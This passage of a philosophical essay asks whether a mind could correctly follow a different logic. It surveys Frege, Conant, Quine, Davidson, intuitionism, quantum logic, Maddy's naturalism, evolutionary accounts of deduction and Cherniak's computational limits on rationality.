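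Meiland's version keeps the shared judgement, but "true-for-Martians" needs explaining. If it means that Martians can't help believing something, it means the same as Frege's "taken to be true". If it means more than that, anyone who uses the term has to say what else it means, and whether the Martians' belief that the coin did not land tails would help them predict which face they would find when they looked under the table.

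### Mad thinkers or no thinkers

Frege's madmen raise a further difficulty, because scholars cannot agree whether he took them to be thinking. Philosophers now call such beings logical aliens.

On one reading, the laws of logic are standards for how minds ought to think, and a mind can fail to meet them. Logical aliens are then possible, but they are wrong. Frege's text contains good evidence for this reading. He wrote that our inability to reject a logical law does not stop us from supposing that other beings reject it, but does stop us from supposing that they are right to. *Frege on the Generality of Logical Laws* adds that rejecting a law takes thought, so beings who reject one must be thinkers.

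On the other reading, following logic is part of what thinking is, so an illogical thinker is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. Frege also wrote that people must acknowledge laws such as the law of identity or "abandon judgement altogether". But he added that he neither disputed nor endorsed this opinion, which somewhat weakens the passage as evidence for this reading.

Taken strictly, the second reading is hard to believe. If every step of a person's thinking had to obey the laws of logic, nobody could ever make a logical mistake, and there would be no point in telling people to be logical. Willert (2024), in *Do Logical Aliens Think?*, proposes a weaker version, which he calls agent-relative because it concerns the thinker rather than each separate thought. A chess player who absent-mindedly moves a knight the wrong way is still playing chess, as long as she accepts the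 correction when someone points out the mistake. A person who won't accept any such correction isn't playing chess at all. Willert holds, and thinks Frege held, that a being can likewise break the laws of logic and still be judging, provided that it is sensitive to those laws and acknowledges their authority. A being that rejected them outright would not be trying to find out what is true.

This fits ordinary mistakes much better, but to defend it as a reading of Frege, Willert has to argue that Frege's refusal to endorse the opinion applied only to the part about human nature forcing people to judge. *Logic, Judgment, and Inference* instead argues that Frege did allow for illogical thought but should not have.

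Someone who rejects the rules of chess may be playing draughts, and playing it well. Similarly, aliens who did not acknowledge the law of non-contradiction might be doing something other than judging, and it might serve them perfectly well. But if Willert is right, they would not be aiming at truth, so they would not have a rival way of getting from true premises to true conclusions.

Oza (2020) argues in *Logical Form and the Limits of Thought* that thinkers have to follow at least modus ponens (from "p" and "if p then q" to "q") and the law of non-contradiction. Several different logics contain both. Oza imagines somebody who looks out of the window and judges that it is raining and not raining, that she should and should not take an umbrella, and that the rain will and will not stop within the hour. She would have judged the same whatever the weather. Her judgements don't explain anything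 she does, and none of them supports any other. Oza finds it hard to see what could make them judgements about rain, but concedes that this is not a decisive argument.

### Conant's disappearing alien

The American philosopher James Conant drew a more radical conclusion in 1991. Conant, in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, takes as his motto a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, that to draw a limit to thought one would have to think both sides of the limit. If so, then even "logical aliens are impossible" goes too far. Spinelli, in *The Logical Alien*, a review of a large book of replies to Conant, sets out the reasoning, which comes to this:

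1. At least some laws of logic are part of what it is to think.
2. To grasp a thought is to grasp what the world would be like if it were true, and what it would be like if it were false.
3. Nobody can say what the world would be like if a thought that broke those laws were true.
4. So nobody grasps any such thought, and nobody grasps what it would be for an alien to think it.
5. So the question whether there could be logical aliens has no content, and neither "yes" nor "no" answers it.

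Suppose an alien judges that the coin landed heads and that it did not, and means by this exactly what we would mean. Nothing the coin could do would make the alien right. We are left with a description of a creature that makes noises, when we meant to describe how it thinks. In Conant's comparison, ordinary fiction describes something that happens not to be so, while a story about a logical alien only seems to describe something.

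Critics have attacked both Conant's reading of Frege and his argument. Barry Stroud doubted the reading, and also doubted that anyone can explain necessary truths. *Frege on the Generality of Logical Laws* calls the reading heroic, because it requires Frege to take back much of what he wrote about the aliens after he has used it.

Spinelli's own objection is to the second step. Husserl distinguished strings of words that mean nothing, such as "but or home", from phrases that mean something impossible, such as "round square". People can wonder whether there are round squares and explain why there aren't any, which they could hardly do if the phrase meant nothing to them. Mathematicians rely on the same ability when they prove something by contradiction. To show that √2 is not a fraction, they suppose that it is and deduce that some whole number is both odd and not odd. They understand the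 supposition well enough to reason from it, even though it could not be true.

This objection seems broadly right to me, though Conant could reply that the mathematicians only follow the rules for manipulating the words. The outcome for Erdmann is much the same either way, because either nobody has managed to describe a rival logic that rejects the basic laws, as Conant holds, or people can describe the alien's belief about the coin and see that it is false, as Spinelli holds.

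### Translating someone who seems to deny logic

Frege, Husserl and Conant argue from what truth or thought must be. W. V. Quine started instead from the evidence an observer could have about what somebody else thinks.

Suppose a traveller meets people whose language nobody has translated. They say "Heads *ko* not heads" of every coin toss, and they say "Heads *ko* tails" even when everyone can see that the coin shows heads. The traveller translates *ko* as "and" and concludes that they believe contradictions, but everything they have said is true if *ko* means "or". It would be unreasonable for her to insist that they think by a different logic when she could correct her translation of one word.

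Quine thought that when people seem to deny an obvious logical law, it is always better to conclude that we have mistranslated them. The only evidence that a word means "and" is that speakers accept a sentence formed with it when they accept both parts, and reject the sentence when they reject either part. Someone who sincerely accepts "A *ko* not A" therefore gives the translator evidence that *ko* does not mean "and", or that she has the wrong word for "not". In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine applied this argument to logicians who propose to give up the law of non-contradiction, writing that a logician who tries to deny the law "only changes the subject".

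Quine's argument resembles Husserl's argument that beings who reject the law must mean something else by "true", but it doesn't depend on an insight into the meaning of truth that a relativist might claim not to share. It is also more limited, because it works only for laws so obvious that a bad translation is more likely than a mistake. People often get complicated logical problems wrong, and a translator who reinterpreted their words after every mistake would mistranslate them.

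Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whom Quine influenced, extended the argument in the 1970s from logic to beliefs in general. An interpreter can observe that a man accepts a sentence, but whether he accepts it depends on both what it means and what he believes. If he says "*Gavo*" while looking at a coin that shows heads, *gavo* may mean "heads", or it may mean "tails" and he has misread the coin. The interpreter can't work out either his meaning or his beliefs without assuming something about the other. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of him. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, although Davidson thought the interpreter had no choice but to follow it.

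The principle allows for disagreement, but only where there is already a lot of agreement. If the man shares most of her beliefs about coins, she can find out that he is wrong about this one. If he seems to believe that coins are alive, have no faces and fall upwards, she no longer has a reason to think his beliefs are about coins. Davidson concluded that nobody could have good evidence of a mind whose beliefs and reasoning were completely different from their own. Like Conant, he did not infer that all minds think alike, because he argued that if the idea of a wholly different way of thinking makes no sense, neither does the claim that everybody shares the same way of thinking.

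### Whose limit is it?

Stephen Stich, who distinguished descriptive from normative pluralism, objected that this tells us about interpreters and not about minds. On his account, to say that a creature believes that the coin landed heads is to say that it is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "The coin landed heads." The less a creature's states interact as ours do, the less well this comparison fits, until none of our sentences can report what the creature believes. But it might still have inner states that come from its senses, change one another and guide what it does. The limits of our way of describing beliefs are therefore not limits on what minds can be like.

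Suppose Ann can interpret Ben, whose reasoning is slightly odd. Ben can interpret Cal, who is a little odder, and so on up to Zoe, whom Ann can't interpret. If being interpretable by Ann were a condition of having thoughts, Zoe would have none, even though her neighbour in the chain can talk with her. Davidson doubted that Ann could know that the creatures further along the chain were interpreting one another, but Ann's inability to know this wouldn't show that Zoe has no thoughts.

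I find Stich's reply convincing against the claim that such minds are impossible, but it gives much less support to Erdmann's view. The mind in the opening example believed the same two premises as everybody else but drew a conclusion that contradicts ours. To say this about a real creature, someone has to identify its premises, which means interpreting it. If nobody can interpret Zoe, she may well be a very unusual thinker, but Ann has no grounds for saying that Zoe's logic conflicts with hers, or for calling it correct or incorrect. So Stich's minds may exist without being an example of two correct logics that contradict each other.

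### A logic without "p or not p"

These arguments mostly concern imaginary beings, but some real people reject a law that Frege thought basic. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer argued from 1908 onwards that mathematicians should not rely on the law of excluded middle, "p or not p". His followers, the intuitionists, think that minds construct mathematics, and they accept a mathematical statement only when there is a proof of it.

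A famous puzzle shows what is at stake. A number is irrational if it is not a fraction of whole numbers, as √2 is not. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power give a rational result? Here is a short proof that it can, in classical logic, the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false:

- Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. Either x is rational or it is not.
- If x is rational, then √2 and √2 are the numbers we want.
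- If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is √2 raised to the power 2, which is 2. So x and √2 are the numbers we want.

The proof doesn't show which pair is right. A classical mathematician accepts it anyway, but an intuitionist objects that it doesn't produce the numbers. She still accepts the result, because √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is exactly 3, and both √2 and log₂ 9 are irrational.

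Intuitionists explain the logical words in terms of proof:

| Statement | What counts as proving it |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | A proof of one of them, and knowing which |
| If A then B | A method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| Not A | A method that turns any proof of A into a contradiction |

With these meanings, to assert "p or not p" as a general law would be to claim that one can prove or refute every statement, which nobody can do. The argument about the coin is still valid, because anyone who has proved "heads or tails" has proved one of the two, and if they have also proved "not heads", the one they proved must be "tails".

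Intuitionists don't claim that some statement is neither true nor false. In fact they can prove that "p or not p" is never false:

1. Suppose it is not the case that p or not p.
2. If p were true, then "p or not p" would be true, which contradicts the supposition. So not p.
3. But if not p, then "p or not p" is true after all, which contradicts the supposition again.
4. So the supposition is false: it is *not not* the case that p or not p.

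A classical logician would cancel the two negations and recover the law, but an intuitionist would not, because showing that a statement can't be refuted doesn't prove it.

In 1929 the mathematician Valery Glivenko showed that this example is typical. Propositional logic deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but not "every" or "some". Glivenko's theorem is that a formula A can be proved in classical propositional logic exactly when "not not A" can be proved in the intuitionists' version.

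Suppose A is a classical theorem containing the letters p and q. An intuitionist can prove A if she may assume "p or not p" and "q or not q", because she can then go through the four combinations of true and false one at a time, as a classical logician would. She can't prove those two assumptions, but she can prove their double negations by the argument above. In her logic, two double negations joined by "and" give the double negation of the whole, and if X implies A, then "not not X" implies "not not A". So she can prove "not not A". Conversely, every intuitionist step is also a classical one, so a classical logician can follow her to "not not A" and then cancel the negations to get A.

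| Formula | Classical theorem? | Intuitionistic theorem? | Is its double negation an intuitionistic theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not (p and not p) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If (p or q) and not p, then q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p or not p | Yes | No | Yes |
| If not not p, then p | Yes | No | Yes |
| For every x, x is F or x is not F | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a case the theorem doesn't cover. An intuitionist can prove the double negation of the statement for each x, but she cannot infer from this the double negation of the statement about every x. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found translations that add negations inside the formula as well as in front of it. These turn every theorem of classical arithmetic into a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic.

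One consequence is that if classical arithmetic is inconsistent, so is intuitionistic arithmetic. Brouwer's theory of the real numbers is further from classical mathematics. It includes the theorem that every function defined on all the real numbers is continuous, which is false as classical mathematicians understand it, but the two sides mean different things by "function".

### Meaning, truth or neither

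Quine thought that the intuitionists, too, had changed the subject. There is a good case for this, since they explain "or" and "not" in a new way, and each side can find a reading on which the other is right. A classical mathematician can take the intuitionist's "p or not p" to mean that somebody could in principle either prove p or refute it, and agree that this is not a law. An intuitionist can read classical theorems with extra negations and agree that they are theorems.

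But a translation can match up the theorems without capturing what people mean. When a classical mathematician says that a certain number exists, she takes herself to mean more than that its absence would lead to a contradiction. The idea that the two sides simply use different words for "not" also has a technical problem. Suppose one language contains both words, the classical *not-c* and the intuitionist *not-i*. Both sides agree that p and its negation contradict each other, and that if p leads to a contradiction we may infer its negation. Now assume *not-i* p. If p were also true, there would be a contradiction, so *not-c* p follows by the rule for *not-c*. The same argument works in reverse. The two words are therefore equivalent, and the intuitionist has to accept for her own negation the law she rejects. She can prevent this by restricting the rules, but she can't simply add the classical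 "not" and keep the rules as they are.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought that the dispute between classical and intuitionist mathematicians was really about truth. Classical mathematicians believe that a statement about all the whole numbers is true or false even if no mind could ever discover which, and intuitionists doubt that this makes sense. If he is right, at least one side is wrong, and their dispute is no more evidence for Erdmann's view than a dispute about the age of the Earth.

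A third possibility is that neither side is wrong, because they want different things from a proof. An intuitionistic proof that a number exists provides a way of finding it, which is useful to anyone writing a program, while classical logic proves more. Oza's view allows for this, since both logics contain modus ponens and the law of non-contradiction. Both sides can also use a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof) to test whether a proof depends on excluded middle, and both will accept the result.

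I suspect that the third answer accounts for most of the mathematics and Dummett's for most of the philosophy. Either way, intuitionism is a problem for Erdmann's argument, which began from the claim that people cannot conceive of a different logic. People have conceived of one, written textbooks about it and learned to use it. They have the same kind of brain as their classical colleagues, and some switch between the two logics.

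Some logicians have gone further and allowed a few contradictions to be true. Their favourite example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. To stop one contradiction from implying everything else, they drop some rules, including the one used in the coin example, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". Suppose A is both true and false, and B is simply false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not A" is true because A is false, but B does not follow. These logicians still expect the coin to be tails up, because they don't think a statement about how a coin fell is ever both true and false. For them, the coin argument is safe only where there are no true contradictions, and whether coins meet that condition depends on what coins are like.

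## Whether logic depends on the kind of world a mind lives in

If the coin argument is safe only where nothing is both true and false, then its safety depends on a fact about coins. The American philosopher Penelope Maddy thinks all of logic depends on facts of this sort. On her view, logic describes a very general structure that most of the visible world happens to have. Unlike Erdmann, who made logic depend on the mind, she makes it depend on the mind's surroundings.

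### Maddy's rudimentary logic

Maddy treats questions about logic as ordinary scientific questions, which she approaches by starting from what people perceive and then testing and correcting it. Sher, in *Logical Realism*, sets out the resulting account, which has three main claims:

1. Much of the large-scale world consists of objects that have properties, stand in relations and depend on one another. Maddy calls this "KF-structure", after Kant and Frege.
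2. A simple "rudimentary logic" holds wherever the world has this structure.
3. Humans believe the simple truths of this logic because their minds can detect the structure, and their minds can do this because they live in a world that mostly has it.

Common sense supports the first claim, and physics explains why it is true. Bonds between atoms hold a coin together, so it has a boundary and moves as a unit. For the third claim, Maddy relies on psychologists' finding that four-month-old infants expect objects to hold together and move along continuous paths. It is less certain whether they inherit this expectation or learn it very early.

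On this account, the coin argument works because of how things with properties behave. If an object is either heads up or tails up, and it is not heads up, then it is tails up.

Maddy's rudimentary logic is weaker than classical logic because real objects and properties lack sharp boundaries. An iron coin that is rusting away reaches a stage where nothing settles whether it is still a coin. "This is a coin" is then neither true nor false, and "this is a coin or it is not" isn't true either. So rudimentary logic has a third truth value, indeterminate, and leaves out the law of excluded middle. Intuitionists also drop this law, but they do so because of what they require of a proof.

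The third value also affects which inferences are reliable.

| Inference | In rudimentary logic | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A or B; not A; so B | Holds | At least one is true, and it isn't A |
| If A then B; A; so B | Holds | B depends on A, and A is true |
| If A then B; not B; so not A | Fails | A isn't true, but it may be indeterminate |
| A leads to a contradiction; so not A | Fails | Again, A may be indeterminate |

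Classical logic also has a peculiar "if", the material conditional, which makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false or B is true. "If this coin is chocolate, it landed tails" is then true of any metal coin. Nothing in the world corresponds to that conditional. The "if" of rudimentary logic is closer to the dependencies that the world does contain, such as a coin falling because someone let go of it.

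Maddy doesn't want mathematicians to give up classical logic. Rudimentary logic is awkward to use, so logicians pretend that every name refers to something, that every property has sharp boundaries and that "if" works in the classical way, much as engineers ignore friction. The results are reliable as long as the pretence doesn't distort anything that matters to the problem.

As Liston (2024) explains in *Penelope Maddy's A Plea for Natural Philosophy*, Maddy holds that logic is open to revision in principle, although human minds are preset to believe that it isn't. The simplest inferences are built into human thinking, so people find them obvious and take them to be necessary, which Maddy thinks is a mistake. People's difficulty in imagining another way of thinking therefore reflects how human minds work and doesn't show that no other way is possible.

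Erdmann and Maddy start from the same difficulty but disagree about what follows. For Maddy, a creature living among coins would be wrong to conclude "heads" from "heads or tails" and "not heads", whatever its brain was like. If another kind of inference worked in another kind of world, it would pass the same test ours passes here, that of leading from truths to truths.

Other philosophers deny that the world could make this much difference. Travis, following Frege, argues that the laws of logic concern only what it is to be true or false, so no law of logic could depend on how anything else happens to be. Sher agrees with Maddy that logic depends on the world, but thinks it depends on features that every possible collection of things must share. For example, if some of the mushrooms in a basket are white or poisonous, and none of them is white, then some are poisonous. The inference would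 still work if we replaced each mushroom with a stone, a star or something that has never existed, and let "white" and "poisonous" stand for any two properties that sort the replacements in the same way. It would work because "some", "none" and "or" do not distinguish one individual from another. Sher concludes that the laws governing such words are necessary, whereas Maddy thinks they only seem necessary.

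Sher's argument shows that changing the objects in a world would not change its logic. The argument's implications for a world without individual objects are less clear, and Maddy believes part of our own world is like that.

### An electron with two spins

Physicists can measure an electron's spin along any direction, and they always get one of two results. A vertical measurement gives spin up or spin down, and a horizontal one gives spin left or spin right. Suppose they take a beam of electrons that were all just measured as spin up, and measure them horizontally. Half turn out left and half right. If they then measure the spin-right electrons vertically again, half come out down, although all of them had been up. In standard quantum mechanics, no electron is ever both definitely up and definitely right.

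In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic that fits this behaviour. A simplified picture of it needs only a sheet of paper. Draw two lines at right angles through a point, one for up and one for down. Draw two more through the same point, at 45 degrees to the first pair, for right and left. An arrow from the point represents the electron's state, and the electron is definitely up when its arrow lies along the "up" line. The logical words then get these meanings:

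- "p and q" holds of the arrows that lie on both lines.
- "p or q" holds of every arrow that someone could make by adding an arrow along one line to an arrow along the other.
- "not p" holds of the arrows at right angles to p, so "not up" means "down".

Every arrow on the paper is the sum of an arrow along "up" and an arrow along "down", so "up or down" always holds. So does "right or left". But the "up" and "right" lines meet only at the central point, where there is no arrow, so "up and right" never holds, and neither do the other three combinations.

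| Statement | Arrows it holds of |
|---|---|
| (up or down) and (right or left) | All of them |
| (up and right) or (up and left) or (down and right) or (down and left) | None |

In classical logic, the distributive law makes these two statements equivalent, because it equates "A and (B or C)" with "(A and B) or (A and C)". The coin argument can fail too. An electron whose spin is down satisfies both "up or right" and "not up", but it doesn't satisfy "right".

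### Putnam's proposal

In 1968 Hilary Putnam argued that physics had shown the distributive law of logic to be false. He compared the law to Euclid's geometry, which people had thought necessarily true until Einstein's physics replaced it. Putnam thought a similar change in logic would remove the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

Putnam's main example was an experiment in which electrons pass through a barrier with two slits and strike a screen, where they build up a pattern of stripes. This pattern differs from the sum of the patterns that each slit produces alone. Someone might predict the sum by using the distributive law to reason that if each electron went through slit 1 or slit 2 and struck a certain part of the screen, then either it went through slit 1 and struck that part or it went through slit 2 and struck that part. Putnam hoped that dropping the law would let him avoid the false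 prediction and still say that every electron went through one slit or the other.

Peter Gibbins and D. B. Pearson showed in 1981 that this explanation of the stripes fails, because the distributive law does not break down in the two-slit experiment. By the ordinary equations of quantum mechanics, a state that lies entirely within the slits at one moment spreads without limit immediately afterwards, so it can't later lie entirely within one limited part of the screen. In quantum logic, therefore, no state satisfies "the electron was at slit 1 or slit 2, and later in this part of the screen". No state satisfies the matching statement for slit 1 alone or for slit 2 alone either. Since no state satisfies either side of the distributive law, the two sides are equivalent and the law holds.

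There is also a good case that the new logic changes the meaning of "or". When an electron is definitely up, "right or left" holds in quantum logic although neither "right" nor "left" does. Nobody uses "or" that way when talking about coins, so Quine's complaint about changing the subject seems fair. Physicists also use ordinary logic to prove results about the arrows and lines, since each arrow either lies on a given line or doesn't. In 1952 David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics that gives each electron a definite path through one slit and still predicts the stripes, without changing logic. Putnam eventually abandoned the proposal.

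The algebra of lines and arrows is still a useful record of which properties an electron can definitely have together. The failure of Putnam's example also does not refute his more general idea that physics might give people a reason to reconsider their logic. Maddy accepts a limited version of this idea. She argues that the world does not seem to consist of individual things on continuous paths at very small scales, so nothing guarantees that rudimentary logic applies there. Her claim is weaker than Putnam's because the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that some other logic is correct.

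### A mind with no objects around it

Humans observe the quantum world only through instruments, which are ordinary objects. But another kind of mind might never encounter ordinary objects. A being that lived deep in the atmosphere of a giant planet, for example, might sense only currents of gas. These currents would have no edges. They would merge, split and fade, and the being would never encounter the same one twice.

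Unlike Lorenz's balloon-measurer, such a being would have no objects to deal with, so it would have little use for names, counting or the idea that this is the same thing as before. It might still think "it is warm here" or "it is windy above". English has similar sentences, such as "it is raining", in which "it" does not refer to any object. The philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed in 1959 how much people could say using only sentences like these. They could say that the warmth is coming from above or below, that it is not coming from above, and so that it is coming from below. The form of the coin argument therefore doesn't need objects, but it does need features that are either present or absent.

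A stranger being might do without those as well. It might navigate extremely well by slightly changing its course in response to every slight change in warmth, as a ship's stabiliser responds to waves, without accepting or rejecting any statement. Its method would differ from human logic but wouldn't contradict it, because the method would contain no premises or conclusions. Anyone could still test the being's expectations by measuring how far they were from the temperatures it later met. It might also find yes-or-no distinctions useful if, say, temperatures above a certain point killed it.

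Nobody can describe this being without using human logic. The description above treats the atmosphere, the currents and the being itself as things with properties, and draws conclusions about them. But we can use logic to describe the being without attributing logic to it, just as a meteorologist can use arithmetic to describe a storm without supposing that the storm does arithmetic.

A more serious worry is that people may find objects everywhere because their minds are built to find them. The history of physics suggests that people can sometimes correct for this. Researchers first thought of electrons as tiny pellets, and learnt otherwise through experiments and ordinary reasoning about the results. But this method could not produce a true description of a world in which no description was true.

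### Whether natural selection explains reliable deduction

Maddy's third claim was that human minds detect the world's structure because they live in it. Evolution is the obvious explanation. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, the philosopher Joshua Schechter asks why people's considered beliefs about logic are mostly right, even though logical truths do not depend on people and nobody perceives them. His answer is that people judge logical truths correctly because they are good at deduction, and they are good at deduction because it helped their ancestors survive. For example, an animal that knows a predator is in one of two groves, and learns that it is not in the first, is safer if it concludes that the predator is in the second. Schechter claims only that such an explanation is possible, and leaves the details to biologists.

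One difficulty is that deduction provides no new information. If someone knows that a glass of water is either here or over there, and that it isn't here, she already has all the information she needs. But she won't walk over to it until she concludes that it is over there. Schechter replies that deduction turns information into a form that can guide action, which is very useful even if the information is old.

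Another difficulty is explaining why deduction works so widely. Our ancestors needed to reason well about food and danger, not about the geology of Mars, yet deduction works for both and, if logicians are right, would work in any possible circumstances. Natural selection could hardly have rewarded that breadth. Schechter thinks it is a by-product of selection for rules that worked in the cases that mattered and were easy to store and use, since a rule without exceptions is easier to store and use than one with them.

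This is biologically plausible, but it has the same weakness as the evolutionary defence of "green" against "grue". Two rules that differ only about Mars would have served our ancestors equally well, so our ancestors' survival is no evidence about which rule is right on Mars. Schechter assumes from the start that classical logic is at least roughly correct and asks how people came to follow it, so he isn't trying to supply that evidence.

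The most general objection, which Schechter takes from Stich, is that natural selection rewards useful beliefs whether or not they are true. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong that a leopard is there, but it may live longer because it runs. Someone has to check useful beliefs against the world to find out which are also true. In *A Second Philosophy of logic* (2014), Maddy's investigator does this by comparing what people believe with what physics, chemistry and the other sciences have found, to see which ways of forming beliefs are reliable and when.

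Schechter replies that deduction, unlike an alarm, is slow, applies to any subject and affects behaviour only indirectly. This suits it to long-term planning, where there is time to think and mistakes have serious consequences. Because people use the same rules to reach welcome and unwelcome conclusions, a bias in either direction would have no obvious advantage.

Deduction may also be too recent for genes to explain it. *The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning* (2012) argues that people have to learn to deduce well, and that the method developed gradually through culture from simpler skills. It compares the belief that people must have been able to deduce before they invented logic to the belief that birds must have had complete wings before they could fly. Schechter leaves room for cultural evolution, and his answer to the puzzle would still hold as long as reliable rules spread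 because they were reliable.

### Cooper's claim that evolution makes the laws

Schechter asks how people's reasoning came to match the laws of logic, but William Cooper denies that there are any independent laws to match. His *Radical Reductionism in Logic* (2001) presents the view that biology is all there is to logic. Scientists need both aerodynamics and an account of how wings evolved to explain how birds fly, but Cooper thinks they need only an evolutionary account to explain reasoning.

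Cooper tries to derive mathematics from population biology in steps. On his account, population biology gives rules for making decisions, those rules give the laws of probability, the laws of probability give deductive logic, and deductive logic gives mathematics. If the biology were different, the logic might be too. *The Evolutionary Derivation of Nonclassical Logics* describes several realistic kinds of population that lead to nonclassical logics, including one whose environment changes at random from season to season.

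An invented example shows why a changing environment matters. Animals of one species can grow either a white or a brown winter coat, and years with and without snow are equally common. Each animal dies after reproducing, and the table gives the average number of its offspring that survive.

| Strategy | Snowy year | Snowless year | Average of the two | Growth over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
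| Always white | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 |
| Always brown | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.80 |
| Half white, half brown | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68 |

An animal that wanted as many offspring as possible on average would always grow a white coat. But a family line that does this shrinks by 4 per cent over one year of each kind, while a line in which a coin toss decides each animal's coat grows by 68 per cent. Natural selection favours the second line, even though in the usual theory of decisions, if white is better than brown, tossing a coin between them can't be better than white.

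This result about evolution is real and surprising, but it doesn't reveal a rival logic. Under the usual theory, anyone whose aim is the long-term growth of the family line should also toss the coin. The two recommendations differ because the aims differ, and both are calculated with ordinary arithmetic.

In *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, Miller (2009) identifies a more basic problem with Cooper's derivation. On Cooper's definition, a conclusion follows from some premises if making the premises probable enough makes the conclusion as probable as anyone likes. If each premise of the coin argument has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 2 per cent, so the chance that the coin fell tails is at least 98 per cent. This last step assumes that the coin fell tails whenever both premises are true, which is what the calculation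 was supposed to establish. Miller points out that the standard laws of probability already contain the whole logic of "and", "or" and "not", so deriving that logic from them achieves nothing. He thinks other versions of the laws might avoid this problem, but nobody has yet fitted them into Cooper's scheme.

Miller also calls the idea that animals evolved to calculate probabilities and maximise expected fitness make-believe. Cooper concedes that such an adaptation would hardly seem possible if humans had not already acquired it. Miller denies that humans have acquired it, because he thinks people decide by guessing and then correcting their mistakes.

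The comparison with flying may even count against Cooper. Wings evolved as they did because of how air behaves, and the animal that looked for the predator in the second grove survived because the predator was there. We can't explain the animal's survival without mentioning where the predator was, just as we can't explain flight without mentioning air.

### Nozick's "true enough"

Robert Nozick proposed that evolution had made reason conform to reality. As *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality* explains, this reversed Kant's view that objects must conform to the mind. On Nozick's account, people find some principles of logic self-evident because those principles have held for long enough to influence human evolution. But they might hold only contingently, and they might be only what he called "true enough".

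For two thousand years, educated people found Euclid's geometry self-evident, though it is very slightly false of the space around the Earth. The error is too small to have affected any animal's survival. If logic is similar, the feeling that a principle must be true is some evidence that it works in familiar surroundings but very little evidence that it works elsewhere. Minds that evolved in other surroundings might find slightly different principles self-evident, and each principle would be an approximation that people could check against the facts.

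The comparison is limited, however, because physicists can say exactly how Euclid's geometry is wrong and by how much, while nobody has done the same for the coin argument. The most serious attempt, quantum logic, required changing what "or" means.

### Using logic to explain logic

Biologists and philosophers use logic whenever they argue that logic evolved. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel concludes that evolution can't be the reason to trust logic. In *The last word*, Nagel (1997) argues that people cannot step outside the basic forms of thought, because even a biological criticism of those forms has to use them. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* describes how he used this argument against Nozick's account of self-evidence. Nozick's account can't reassure someone who doubts that her logic is reliable, because she would need to trust her logic to follow it.

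Naturalists such as Maddy can accept this. She doesn't offer evolution as a foundation for logic and sees no need for one outside science. Scientists used their eyes to study eyesight and discovered that every human eye has a blind spot, so an investigation that relies on an ability can still find faults in it. Schechter's aim is similarly modest. He says it would be troubling if the reliability of people's reasoning turned out to be inexplicable, but he doesn't say they must explain it before they may trust their reasoning.

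Maddy herself accused Quine of arguing in a circle when he proposed to test the laws of logic by experience, since any such test would assume some of those laws. Sher's answer, which also helps Maddy, is that someone revising logic has to hold some of it fixed, but can hold different parts fixed at different times and can also draw on mathematics and physics.

The answer works less well for principles that every test relies on. When a prediction fails, scientists conclude that something they assumed was wrong, which they could not do if they were willing to accept both the prediction and its failure. An explanation of why people refuse to accept both might be true, and it might even show that animals that accepted both would soon die, but Nagel is right that nobody could use it to decide whether to accept both.

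## How limits of time, memory and communication shape reasoning

A person who notices that two of her beliefs contradict each other will usually give one of them up. Noticing a contradiction is harder, because many contradictions involve several beliefs, and the work of searching for them grows so quickly with the number of beliefs that no physical mind could always finish.

### Why no physical mind can be fully logical

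Suppose someone believes that a coin landed heads or tails, that it did not land heads, and that it did not land tails. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so comparing them in pairs would miss the contradiction. A truth table reveals it by listing every combination of true and false for the basic statements.

| It landed heads | It landed tails | "Heads or tails" | "Not heads" | "Not tails" |
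|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

No row of the truth table makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. A table for two basic statements has four rows, and each further independent statement doubles that number, so n statements need 2ⁿ rows. As n grows, the table soon becomes too large to check in a reasonable time, even for a computer that checks a billion rows a second.

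| Independent statements | Rows | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | about 10²⁵ years |

The last row comes from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), where he imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ rows a second. If it had run since the big bang, which Cherniak put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows, too few for 138 statements. On the modern estimate of 13.8 billion years, it would fail at 137. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more statements. Cherniak roughly estimated that a human mind holds three million items, more than two million of them memories of particular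 events.

Good programs often settle much larger problems than row-by-row checking of a truth table can, because they rule out whole blocks of rows at once. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of beliefs, and none exists if P is smaller than NP, a conjecture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Once beliefs contain "every" and "some", even unlimited time is not enough. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether a conclusion follows from such premises. Cherniak pointed out that the ideally rational agent of many philosophical theories would have to be able to tell in every case.

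### Beliefs in separate files

Finite minds have to choose which beliefs to compare. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, started from psychologists' finding that people can actively think about only around six items at a time. They keep everything else in long-term memory and look it up by subject.

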